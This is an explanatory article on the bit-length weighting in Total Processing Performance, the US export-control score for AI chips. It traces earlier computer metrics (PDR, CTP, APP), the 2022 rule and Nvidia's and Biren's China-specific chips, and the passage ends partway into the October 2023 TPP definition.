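# Bit-length weighting in Total Processing Performance, the US export-control score for AI chips

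## Multiply-accumulate operations, number formats and chip export rules

Total processing performance (TPP) is the score used in US export rules to rank artificial intelligence chips. It is a chip's peak rate of arithmetic multiplied by the length in bits of the inputs to each multiplication. Exporters need a government licence to send a chip with a high enough score to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, gave the score its present form in October 2023 and has since used it to set limits for licence applications and for whole data centres.

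### Multiplying and adding

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To compute each output, the chip multiplies every input by a weight (a number set during training) and adds the products. With inputs 2, 3 and 5 and weights 0.5, 1 and −1, the output is 1 + 3 − 5 = −1. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, one for each input-output pair. When the chip processes many lists at once, such as one for each word of a prompt, it is multiplying two large matrices.

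Networks do comparatively little other arithmetic. In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, layers of this kind hold roughly two thirds of the parameters and do a similar share of the arithmetic, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The attention step, which relates the words of a text to one another, also consists largely of matrix products.

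AI chips do the multiplying and the adding in one step, the multiply-accumulate (MAC):

D = A × B + C

Here A is an input, B is a weight, C is the running total and D is the new total. One MAC contains a multiplication and an addition, so manufacturers by convention count it as two operations. A datasheet figure of 100 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) therefore means the chip can do 50 trillion MACs per second. The export rules start from MacTOPS, the number of MACs in trillions per second, and the factor of 2 in the TPP formula converts this to the datasheet figure.

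The same factor appears in estimates of how much computation training takes. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads, each weight is used in one MAC, which counts as two operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Patel and Singh list GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, at 3.1 × 10²³ operations in training. A single chip running continuously at 100 TFLOPS would take about 98 years to do that many, which is why companies train on thousands of chips at once.

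All these rates are theoretical peaks, the speeds a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Datasheets often list two. The dense rate assumes the chip carries out every multiplication. The sparse rate, which is twice as high, assumes engineers have set two of every four weights to zero in a regular pattern so the chip can skip those multiplications. TPP uses only the dense rate, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its 2023 analysis of the rules.

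### How a chip stores a number

Most AI arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Islam and Mikaitis (2026), in *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic*, give the general form:

x = (−1)ˢ × m × 2ᵉ

The sign bit s makes the number positive or negative. The significand m holds the digits and normally lies between 1 and 2, so the chip omits the leading 1 and stores only the fraction after it, in the mantissa bits. The exponent e sets the position of the binary point. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps within it. *FP8-LM* (2023), a paper on training language models with 8-bit numbers, describes the choice between 8-bit layouts as a balance between range and step size.

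The number 5.3 equals 1.325 × 2², and shorter formats store it less precisely. FP16, the standard 16-bit format, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. The mantissa bits divide the interval from 4 to 8 into 1,024 steps, so 5.3 is stored as about 5.3008. The 8-bit layout E4M3 (four exponent bits, three mantissa bits) has only eight steps in that interval, at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and so on, so 5.3 becomes 5.5. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026) describes an FP4 layout with two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. Apart from the sign, this layout can hold only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so 5.3 becomes 6.

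| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | 5.3 becomes | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 5.3008 | 0.015% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5.3125 | 0.24% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 5.5 | 3.8% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 5 | 5.7% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 6 | 13% |
| INT8, steps of 1 | whole numbers | 127 | 5 | 5.7% |
| INT8, steps of 1/16 | whole numbers × 1/16 | 7.94 | 5.3125 | 0.24% |

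Two formats of the same bit length can differ considerably. BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16 and three more exponent bits, so its steps are eight times as coarse and its range is much wider. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), which proposed E4M3 and E5M2, recommends E4M3 for weights and for the values passed between layers, and E5M2 for gradients, which are used to correct the weights during training. *Unit Scaling* (2023) lists competing versions of both layouts, with exponent limits that differ by one. These differences don't affect TPP, because its formula uses only the total number of bits.

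INT8 has no exponent. *A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul* (2024) contrasts INT8, which covers the whole numbers from −128 to 127 in equal steps, with E4M3, which runs from −448 to 448 in steps that widen away from zero. In practice, engineers choose a scale for the integers. With steps of 1/16, the chip stores 5.3 as 85, meaning 85/16 or 5.3125, which is much closer than E4M3 gets. However, nothing above 7.94 fits on that scale, and 0.01 rounds to zero, while E4M3 can store it as about 0.0098.

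This matters for language models because a few of the values passing between their layers are very large. Patel and Singh report that in models beyond roughly 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers are often around a hundred times the typical value. If engineers set the INT8 scale so that an outlier maps to 127, a typical value maps to about 1, and nearly all the detail below that is lost. Engineers can avoid this by, for example, handling the outliers separately at higher precision.

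FP4 always needs this kind of help because its largest value is 6. The usual method is block scaling, in which a group of neighbouring numbers shares one scale factor. In the MX formats, published in 2023 by the Open Compute Project (an industry body for data-centre hardware), 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that is always a power of two. This raises FP4 storage from 4 to 4.25 bits per number, but the elements multiplied are still four bits long.

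### Inputs and accumulator

A label such as FP8 describes only A and B, the inputs to the multiplication. A separate store called the accumulator holds the running total, C, which usually has many more bits.

The running total needs a more precise format than the inputs. If a chip kept the total in E4M3, which moves in steps of 2 between 16 and 32, then 16 + 0.5 would round back to 16. Adding 0.5 a hundred times would leave the total at 16 instead of 66. By a formula that Islam and Mikaitis quote, an accumulator would need 43 bits to sum a block of 32 E4M3 products without rounding error, and 73 bits for E5M2. Real chips use fewer bits. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, appears to use a 25-bit accumulator for 8-bit inputs, based on earlier measurements that they cite.

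For TPP, the bit length of an operation is that of the longest input to the multiplication. When a chip multiplies two FP8 numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit total, the bit length is therefore 8.

### Silicon, memory and links

Performance density, the companion measure to TPP in the export rules, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's non-planar logic dies. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Logic dies hold the arithmetic units and their control circuits, and an AI chip usually packages one or more of them with separate stacks of memory. In a planar transistor, the current runs through a flat channel under the gate, the part that switches the current on and off. In a non-planar transistor, the gate wraps around a raised channel on several sides, which lets manufacturers make the transistor smaller without losing control of the current. CSET puts the change from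 planar to non-planar transistors at about the 16-nanometre generation.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, and it often limits speed long before arithmetic does. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip fetches each weight for each new token and uses it once. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so a memory that delivers 2 terabytes per second supplies a trillion weights per second, enough for 2 trillion operations, or 2% of what a 100-TFLOPS chip could do. Using 8-bit weights doubles the number of operations the memory can support, whether or not the chip's peak rate changes. When the model reads a long prompt, the chip reuses each weight for many tokens at once, and the arithmetic units become the limit.

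Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. It matters because the largest models do not fit in any one chip's memory.

### The control list and the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to *BIS guiding principles*, the security of the United States is the agency's "paramount concern". Its main instrument is the Commerce Control List, which catalogues items by type and technical parameters and gives each entry a five-character code. The entry for AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics, A stands for equipment and components, and 090 identifies the entry. Paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b cover an upper and a lower class of chip, and TPP is a major factor in determining which class a chip belongs to. According to *Classify your item*, the agency's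 guide for exporters, a company can classify a product itself, ask the manufacturer, or request a ruling from BIS. An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

An exporter may need a licence for a listed chip, depending on where the chip is going and who will receive it. The rules are strictest for Macau, for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China), and for companies headquartered in any of these places, wherever they operate. Other destinations are also covered, and their number grew in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the new rule restored earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4 (countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns) and added Indonesia, Malaysia,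 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives a higher risk of diversion as the reason for adding those five. It also requires a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to companies from arms-embargoed countries.

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a license application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while a presumption of approval means they expect to grant it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for Macau and the embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. It set a presumption of approval for the other destinations it covered, unless the customer's headquarters or parent company was in Macau or a D:5 country.

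The United States has since loosened its policy on exporting some chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials review exports from the United States to China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must check the chip's specifications, including its TPP. Export applications for China that don't meet these conditions still face a presumption of denial.

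### The score in its simplest form

A hypothetical chip has a dense peak of 100 TFLOPS, or 50 trillion MACs per second, on 16-bit numbers. Its dense peak on 8-bit integers is 200 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), or 100 trillion MACs per second.

- At 16 bits: 2 × 50 × 16 = 1,600
- At 8 bits: 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600

Both results are 1,600, so the chip's TPP is 1,600. If they had differed, the higher one would have counted. With 250 TOPS at 8 bits, for example, the same chip would score 2,000. Adding a 4-bit mode at 400 TOPS would not change the score, because 400 × 4 is also 1,600. The score stays the same as long as a chip's speed doubles each time the bit length halves.

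The formula weights operations by bit length alone, even though they also differ greatly in range and rounding error. It counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, which may not reflect their relative value.

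## Word-length weighting in computer export controls before 2022

US export officials weighted arithmetic by bit length long before AI chips existed. From around 1970 they rated computers by Processing Data Rate (PDR), in millions of bits per second. In *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a report for the Commerce Department, Lawrence (1989) called PDR "essentially a bit processing rate". An evaluator took a weighted sum of the bits in an instruction and the bits in an operand (a number the instruction works on), then divided it by the time the operation took. The evaluator did this for floating-point arithmetic and again for fixed-point arithmetic, in which the binary point stays in one place, as it does for integers. The higher result was the processor's PDR.

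Evaluators had to use the shortest operand the machine could handle, with a minimum of 16 bits for fixed-point numbers and 30 for floating-point numbers. A computer with 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point modes therefore got its floating-point rating at 32 bits, even if it processed more bits per second at 64. Lawrence objected that short operands were not the most important in much scientific work, and suggested taking the highest rate over all operand lengths, as TPP now does. Lawrence also wanted officials to write down the reasons for their definitions, because otherwise nobody could tell how to apply the rules to a new kind of machine.

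Some experts doubted that a single number could work. In *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (1988), Bailey, Brooks and colleagues proposed replacing the floating-point version of PDR with four sets of timed test programs, each with its own export limit. One set tested logical operations on bits, and the others tested different kinds of floating-point work. They argued that a combined score makes sense only if the evaluator knows which operations the buyer's programs will use, and export officials often don't. That objection applies to any fixed set of weights, including TPP's.

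### Composite Theoretical Performance

In June 1990 CoCom, through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War, adopted a new formula that still rated each computer with a single number, called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), CTP accounted for differences in word length between computers and could rate small machines as well as large ones. It was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

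The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) contains the full method. For each arithmetic unit, the exporter found the calculating rate R and multiplied it by a word-length factor L:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

TP is the unit's theoretical performance and WL is the word length in bits. If an operation used operands of different lengths, the longest counted. The exporter repeated the calculation for every word length the unit supported and kept the highest result. TPP has both rules too. To rate a whole computer, the exporter added up its units' results, counting the fastest in full and each of the others at 75% if the units shared memory.

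The factor works out as follows:

- At 64 bits: 1/3 + 64/96 = 1
- At 32 bits: 1/3 + 32/96 = 2/3
- At 16 bits: 1/3 + 16/96 = 1/2
- At 8 bits: 1/3 + 8/96 = 5/12

TPP's weight is the bit length. Dividing it by 64 puts it on the same scale as the earlier word-length weight, so a 64-bit operation counts as 1 in both.

| Word length | CTP factor | TPP weight, as a share of the 64-bit weight | CTP factor ÷ TPP share |
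|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 8 bits | 0.417 | 0.125 | 3.33 |

CTP discounts short words much less than TPP does, because its weighting factor, which can be written as (32 + WL)/96, adds 32 bits to each operation's word length. An 8-bit operation counts for five sixths of a 16-bit one under CTP and half under TPP.

Halving the word length and doubling the speed raises a score that uses the CTP factor, whatever the starting length, but leaves TPP unchanged. For example, a chip that does 100 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits, 200 trillion at 8 bits and 400 trillion at 4 bits has a TPP of 1,600 in every mode. With the CTP factor, the same rates become 50, 83 and 150 trillion weighted operations per second, so the 4-bit mode scores three times as high as the 16-bit mode.

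Before applying the word-length factor L, the CTP method divided the rate of fixed-point additions by three. An 8-bit integer addition therefore counted as 5/12 × 1/3, or about 0.14, of a 64-bit floating-point operation, which is close to TPP's 0.125. The 2001 text describes floating-point numbers as "typically 32 or 64" bits long, so most of the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic of the time would have been on integers. L gave short words more weight than their length alone would justify, but the separate reduction for integers usually applied to them too. TPP gives INT8 and FP8 the same weight.

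CTP also used purely proportional weights for special logic processors, which used none of the ordinary arithmetic or logic operations that the method listed. For these, the exporter multiplied the number of results per second by WL/64 and skipped the factor L. An 8-bit result therefore counted for one eighth of a 64-bit one, as it would under TPP. The Export Administration Regulations describe the 64 as a way to normalise to a 64-bit operation, but they don't explain why these processors got proportional weights and ordinary arithmetic did not.

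### The unexplained constants

The regulation gives no reason for the 1/3 or the 96 either. Whoever chose them evidently wanted a 64-bit operation to count as 1, but many other formulas would do that, such as WL/64 or 1/2 + WL/128. The documents in which BIS later argued for dropping CTP don't justify the constants. If the government ever published a reason, it is most likely in a guide to CTP from November 1991.

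Before the formula took effect, the computer engineer Gordon Bell called its constants "random" in *If you like pointless exercises*, a May 1991 Computerworld column. Bell, then chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, also objected that a machine doing fast logic on 16-bit data could score as high as one doing 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the 2001 formula, the logic machine would have had to be six times as fast to do so, because the method divided simple logic rates by three and L then halved the result.

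Bell preferred the old PDR, which was close to manufacturers' advertised peak speeds and which a buyer could check by experiment. Bell described it as an acceptable guide to 64-bit arithmetic. This is hard to reconcile with Lawrence's account, in which PDR rewarded speed on the shortest operands.

CTP lasted about 15 years, and governments repeatedly raised its limits as computers got faster. The United States and Japan set their threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS in 1991 and raised it to 1,500 less than three years later. By October 2001 the US control list covered computers above 6,500 MTOPS, and by 2005 the international limit was 190,000.

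### Why 64-bit arithmetic replaced it

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The change followed an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) attributes part of CTP's failure to short words. Cheap microprocessors had by then acquired multimedia extensions, instructions that process several short numbers at once for tasks such as video. Exporters had to count these operations, which overstated a computer's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

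The word-length factor can explain at least some of that. A unit that can do either one 64-bit operation or two 32-bit operations per cycle scores 1 in its 64-bit mode and 4/3 in its 32-bit mode, so CTP credited it with a third more than its 64-bit speed. Proportional weights would have given both modes the same score. BIS went further than proportional weighting and stopped counting short words.

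Its larger concern was vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and these machines usually got much closer to their theoretical peak on real programs than clusters of ordinary processors did. The government considered vector machines more important for national security, yet CTP rated them similarly to clusters. CTP had also become hard to calculate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), exporters sometimes needed proprietary details of a computer's design, and even then experts disagreed on the result.

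BIS considered alternatives, such as counting processors or including memory and interconnect bandwidth in the formula. It rejected them because they were hard to define or required additional confidential data from manufacturers.

### How Adjusted Peak Performance works

APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of these operations per cycle by the clock speed, applies a weight for the type of processor, and adds up the results:

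APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in teraFLOPS. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraFLOPS (WT). A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, as in TPP.

One example in the guide is a cluster of ordinary servers, each with two dual-core AMD Opteron chips. Each core counts as a processor under APP, so a server has four. Each core runs at 2.6 GHz and completes one multiply-accumulate per cycle.

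- Peak rate of one processor: 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0052 teraFLOPS
- Weighted: 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT
- Four processors: 4 × 0.00156 = 0.00624 WT

The whole cluster also scores 0.00624 WT, however many servers it has, because APP doesn't add up the scores of machines joined by a standard network such as Ethernet. The Cray XT3 used processors of the same speed but connected them with a network of Cray's own design, so all of them counted. With 1,024 processors it scored about 1.6 WT, more than twice the 0.75 WT limit in force in 2006.

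The weights for processor type made a large difference. One processor of the NEC SX-8, a vector supercomputer, had a peak of 0.016 teraFLOPS, about three times that of the Opteron core, but its score of 0.0144 WT was about nine times the Opteron core's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security publicly explained these weights, unlike the constants in CTP. It based the 0.9 on how vector machines performed on important applications and on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large system of linear equations. It called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how other machines compared with vector machines over a representative range of programs. It did not publish the measurements with the rule, so readers can't check the numbers.

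APP counts 64-bit operations in full and 32-bit operations not at all, rather than weighting them by bit length on a sliding scale. BIS chose this cut-off because it judged 64-bit floating-point speed the best way to tell vector systems from others, and because excluding shorter words removed the inflation they had caused in scores. Both reasons concern the scientific computing of the time, such as weapons simulation, and don't depend on how useful 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic might be for other work.

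### What the measure misses in an AI chip

Neural networks do most of their arithmetic in the formats that APP ignores. According to the guide, a computer without 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero. A chip with no 64-bit mode therefore scores 0 WT, however fast it is at 16 bits. If it does 100 TFLOPS at 16 bits, its TPP is 1,600.

APP can also rank AI chips in the wrong order. Suppose one chip performs 10 TFLOPS at 64 bits and 100 at 16 bits, and another performs 1 TFLOPS at 64 bits and 1,000 at 16 bits. With the non-vector weight, the first has an APP of 3 WT and the second 0.3 WT. Their TPPs are 1,600 and 16,000. The second chip is likely to be far more useful for training a language model, as long as its memory can keep up, but its APP is a tenth of the first chip's.

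The designers of APP foresaw accelerators, the add-on chips that take over heavy arithmetic from a computer's main processor. In its guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a hypothetical future server with a four-core processor and a coprocessor containing 64 floating-point engines. The server scores 0.0864 WT, of which the coprocessor contributes 0.0768. The Bureau assumed that the engines work at 64 bits. If they handled only 32-bit numbers, they would add nothing and the score would fall to 0.0096 WT.

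APP remains in use for computers. The October 2023 control list sets the limit for a digital computer at 70 WT, which a non-vector machine reaches at about 233 teraFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic. As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required an APP figure on licence applications for computers in Category 4, the computer section of the list, and Intel publishes APP values for its processors. When BIS wrote its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, however, it counted short words again and multiplied each chip's operations per second by the bit length of the operation.

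## The October 2022 chip rule and the A800 and H800

The first general US rule on exports of AI chips took effect on 21 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 3A090 for it and required a licence to send any chip in that entry to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. A chip belonged in the entry if it met two conditions at once:

- Its operation rate in TOPS, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was 4,800 or more.
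- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

The first condition, usually written as bits × TOPS, is an early form of TPP. The two formulas give the same result if an exporter counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations and uses the bit length of the inputs. For the second condition, the exporter added up the traffic in both directions over all of the chip's inputs and outputs except its links to working memory, so memory bandwidth did not affect whether a chip needed a licence.

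### How exporters calculated the score

In an example from the rule's technical notes, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits. As with TPP, only dense rates counted, and the highest result became the chip's score. Exporters used the theoretical peak rate with every processing element running, which was assumed to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's manuals or brochures. If a chip had several kinds of processing unit, exporters added the units' scores. For analog units, which have no obvious bit length, they multiplied the rate by 8.

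The notes defined the bit length of an operation as "equal to the highest bit length of any input or output of that operation". Counting outputs can raise the score, because the running total is usually longer than the inputs. If a chip multiplies 16-bit numbers and produces a 32-bit total, a literal reading gives a bit length of 32 instead of 16, which doubles the score. The worked example suggests that BIS meant the shorter, advertised format, but it doesn't mention outputs.

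### The A100 and the 4,800 line

Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, shows how the formula worked. The rates below are Nvidia's published dense peaks. Tensor cores are the parts of the chip that multiply matrices.

| Tensor core format | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | Bits × TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| TF32 | 156 | 32 | 4,992 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
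| INT8 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| INT4 | 1,248 | 4 | 4,992 |

Four of the five rows score 4,992. One of them is TF32, a format the chip stores in 32 bits although it uses only 19 of them in the multiplication. Counting 19 bits would lower that row to 2,964, but the A100's score would not change because the other three rows would still reach 4,992.

The A100 exceeded the threshold by 4%, or 12 TFLOPS at 16 bits. Its chip-to-chip link, NVLink, runs at 600 GB/s according to Nvidia's datasheet, exactly the threshold for the second condition. The chip also has a 64 GB/s connection to the rest of the computer, which would bring the total to 664 GB/s. BIS probably set both thresholds with this chip in mind. The Commerce Department had already restricted the A100's export in late August, before the rule came out.

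### Why a chip had to meet both conditions

Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging partial results, so slow links make a fast chip less useful for this work. By requiring both fast arithmetic and fast links, BIS could avoid restricting chips that were fast but meant to work mostly on their own, such as those in gaming cards. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the official briefing on the rule, said BIS had kept its measures narrow to affect commerce as little as possible.

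A designer could keep a chip outside the entry by getting below just one of the two limits. For example, a chip with a transfer rate of 599 GB/s was outside it no matter how fast its arithmetic was.

For the A100, Nvidia could have done this by lowering the operation rate by a little under 4%, but it cut the link by a third instead. That approach probably appealed partly because it also worked for the A100's successor, the H100. The H100's dense peak is about 990 TFLOPS at 16 bits, for a score of about 15,800, so Nvidia would have had to cut its arithmetic speed by roughly 70% to get below 4,800.

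### Nvidia's two China chips

The A800 came first, in November 2022. In *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, Lee (2022) compared a Chinese distributor's specifications for the A800 with those of the A100 and found that the chip-to-chip transfer rate had fallen from 600 to 400 GB/s. The A800 otherwise appeared compatible with the A100, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, which mattered because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate. Nvidia had estimated that the restrictions could affect about $400 million of sales to China in one quarter.

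The H800, a version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Nvidia declined to say how the two differed. A chip industry source in China said the main change was that the link between chips was about half as fast, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023). Engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later put the link speed at 400 GB/s for the H800 and 900 GB/s for the H100. They also said the H800 had much less 64-bit performance, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for training language models. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800 when Nvidia announced it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

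| Chip | Bits × TOPS | Chip-to-chip link | Licence needed for China under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No |

The rule therefore blocked the A100 but allowed the H800, which could do about three times as much arithmetic.

### What the slower link cost

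Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800's link was a clear downgrade for data centres where thousands of chips work together. This is partly true, but NVLink usually joined only the eight or so chips inside one server. Traffic between servers went over a separate network, which Nvidia had not slowed down.

The slowdown depends on how long the chips spend waiting for data. Suppose an A100 cluster spends 10% of each training step waiting for transfers over NVLink. On A800s those transfers take 1.5 times as long, so the step takes 0.90 + 0.15 = 1.05 times as long, or 5% longer. Going from an H100 to an H800 makes the transfers take 2.25 times as long, so with the same 10% share the step takes 12.5% longer. If engineers can schedule all the transfers to happen while the chips are calculating, the step takes no longer than before.

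DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days for the whole cluster. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and these are spread over many servers, so the chips must send each other a lot of data. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four servers and overlapped most of the transfers with arithmetic. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip to manage communication.

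Those 20 blocks are a substantial 15% of the chip, but the export version's reduced link can't be the only reason they were needed. The same blocks also handled traffic between servers, so an H100 would have needed some of them too. DeepSeek put the usable speed of the H800's reduced link at 160 GB/s, more than three times the 50 GB/s of the network between servers.

In a 2025 paper, DeepSeek gave a more direct example of harm. It had avoided splitting individual matrix multiplications across several chips during training because the H800's link made this inefficient. Neither document compares V3's training with the same run on H100s, so the total harm is unknown. DeepSeek did show that a company with good engineers could train a leading model on chips that the 2022 rule had let through.

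### Biren's BR100

Chinese designers had the same incentive, because the rule also covered foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Biren, a Shanghai start-up, relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. Its BR100 consists of two dies in one package and does 2,048 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, which gives it a score of 16,384.

SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* reports that Biren cut the number of 64 GB/s links on the BR100 from eight to seven. Including a 128 GB/s connection of another type, the total fell from 640 GB/s to 576 GB/s, which is 4% below the limit. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), summarising a Financial Times report, gives the same two totals and quotes an unnamed senior Biren engineer as saying that there were several ways to calculate the transfer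 rate.

SemiAnalysis doubted that the US government could check whether the eighth link was disabled. It also noted that each die in the BR100 had an 896 GB/s connection to the other die, and that the rule did not specify whether "integrated circuit" meant a die or a finished package. CSET later wrote that the controls had applied at the highest level of integration from the start. On that reading, the connection between the dies is internal to the BR100 and doesn't count towards its transfer rate.

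The ambiguity still hurt Biren. The South China Morning Post reported that TSMC suspended supplies to the company before deciding whether the rule covered Biren's chips, although Biren had concluded that it did not.

### Complaints about "operations"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked for public comments on the rule and answered them in October 2023. The most basic complaint was that the rule measured trillions of operations per second without defining an operation, and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another commenter asked for a formula. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and could be done in multiple ways.

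The A100 shows how much this could matter. It performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, and three ways of counting them give very different scores:

- One operation per multiply-accumulate, at 16 bits: 156 × 16 = 2,496
- Two operations, at 16 bits: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- Two operations, at the 32 bits of the running total: 312 × 32 = 9,984

The A100 would have been far below the threshold under the first method. The notes pointed towards the second method because they required exporters to count each operation within a matrix operation and to use the performance figure in the chip's brochure. An unconventional chip might have no comparable brochure figure.

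The rule counted operations differently for what it called primitive computational units, such as artificial neurons built directly in hardware. It counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit with N inputs updated its output. This matches ordinary arithmetic if N is the number of incoming values. Multiplying four values by four weights and adding the products takes four multiplications and three additions, or seven operations. However, the notes also counted each adjustable weight stored in the unit as an input, so N in this example is eight and the formula gives 15, about twice the actual number of operations.

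One commenter worried that the terms "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations could cover almost any data processing, including a network switch's. BIS replied that it hadn't intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. Another commenter noted that programmable chips have no inherent calculating capability and asked for a practical manual. BIS considered writing a practitioner's guide, like the one it had published for Adjusted Peak Performance, but decided to simplify the rule's text instead.

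Another comment asked how to add up the transfer rate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that it was keeping this parameter and had rewritten the notes to make it clearer. This answer appears to be a mistake, because the new criteria contain no transfer rate. BIS's press release for the new rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), announced the removal of "interconnect bandwidth".

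### The end of the interconnect test

BIS kept the limit of 4,800 for arithmetic and replaced the transfer-rate condition with a test of performance density. According to Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the change appeared to ban the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2, another chip adapted for China, for all Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. AMD had been considering China versions of its MI250 and MI300 chips, and the new rule ended those plans too.

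The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had studied the effects of the 2022 controls, using open-source reporting, public comments and information from the intelligence community. It found that certain chips outside those controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS named no chips in that finding and gave no measurements, though CSET connected it with the products Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek's later work with the H800 supports the finding.

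## The October 2023 definition of TPP, clause by clause

On 17 November 2023, total processing performance (TPP) replaced bits × TOPS in entry 3A090. To address the complaints about undefined operations, BIS had written four new technical notes with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which gives it advice from industry. The first three notes define TPP, and the fourth defines performance density.

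CSET considered TPP extremely similar to the score it replaced and thought the rewrite mainly added detail to help exporters comply. The A100, for example, scores 4,992 under both. But the new notes clarify some points that the old ones left open, and a few of these clarifications can halve or double a chip's score.

### The formula and the factor of 2

Note 1 gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

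The exporter adds this up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulates (MACs), in trillions per second.

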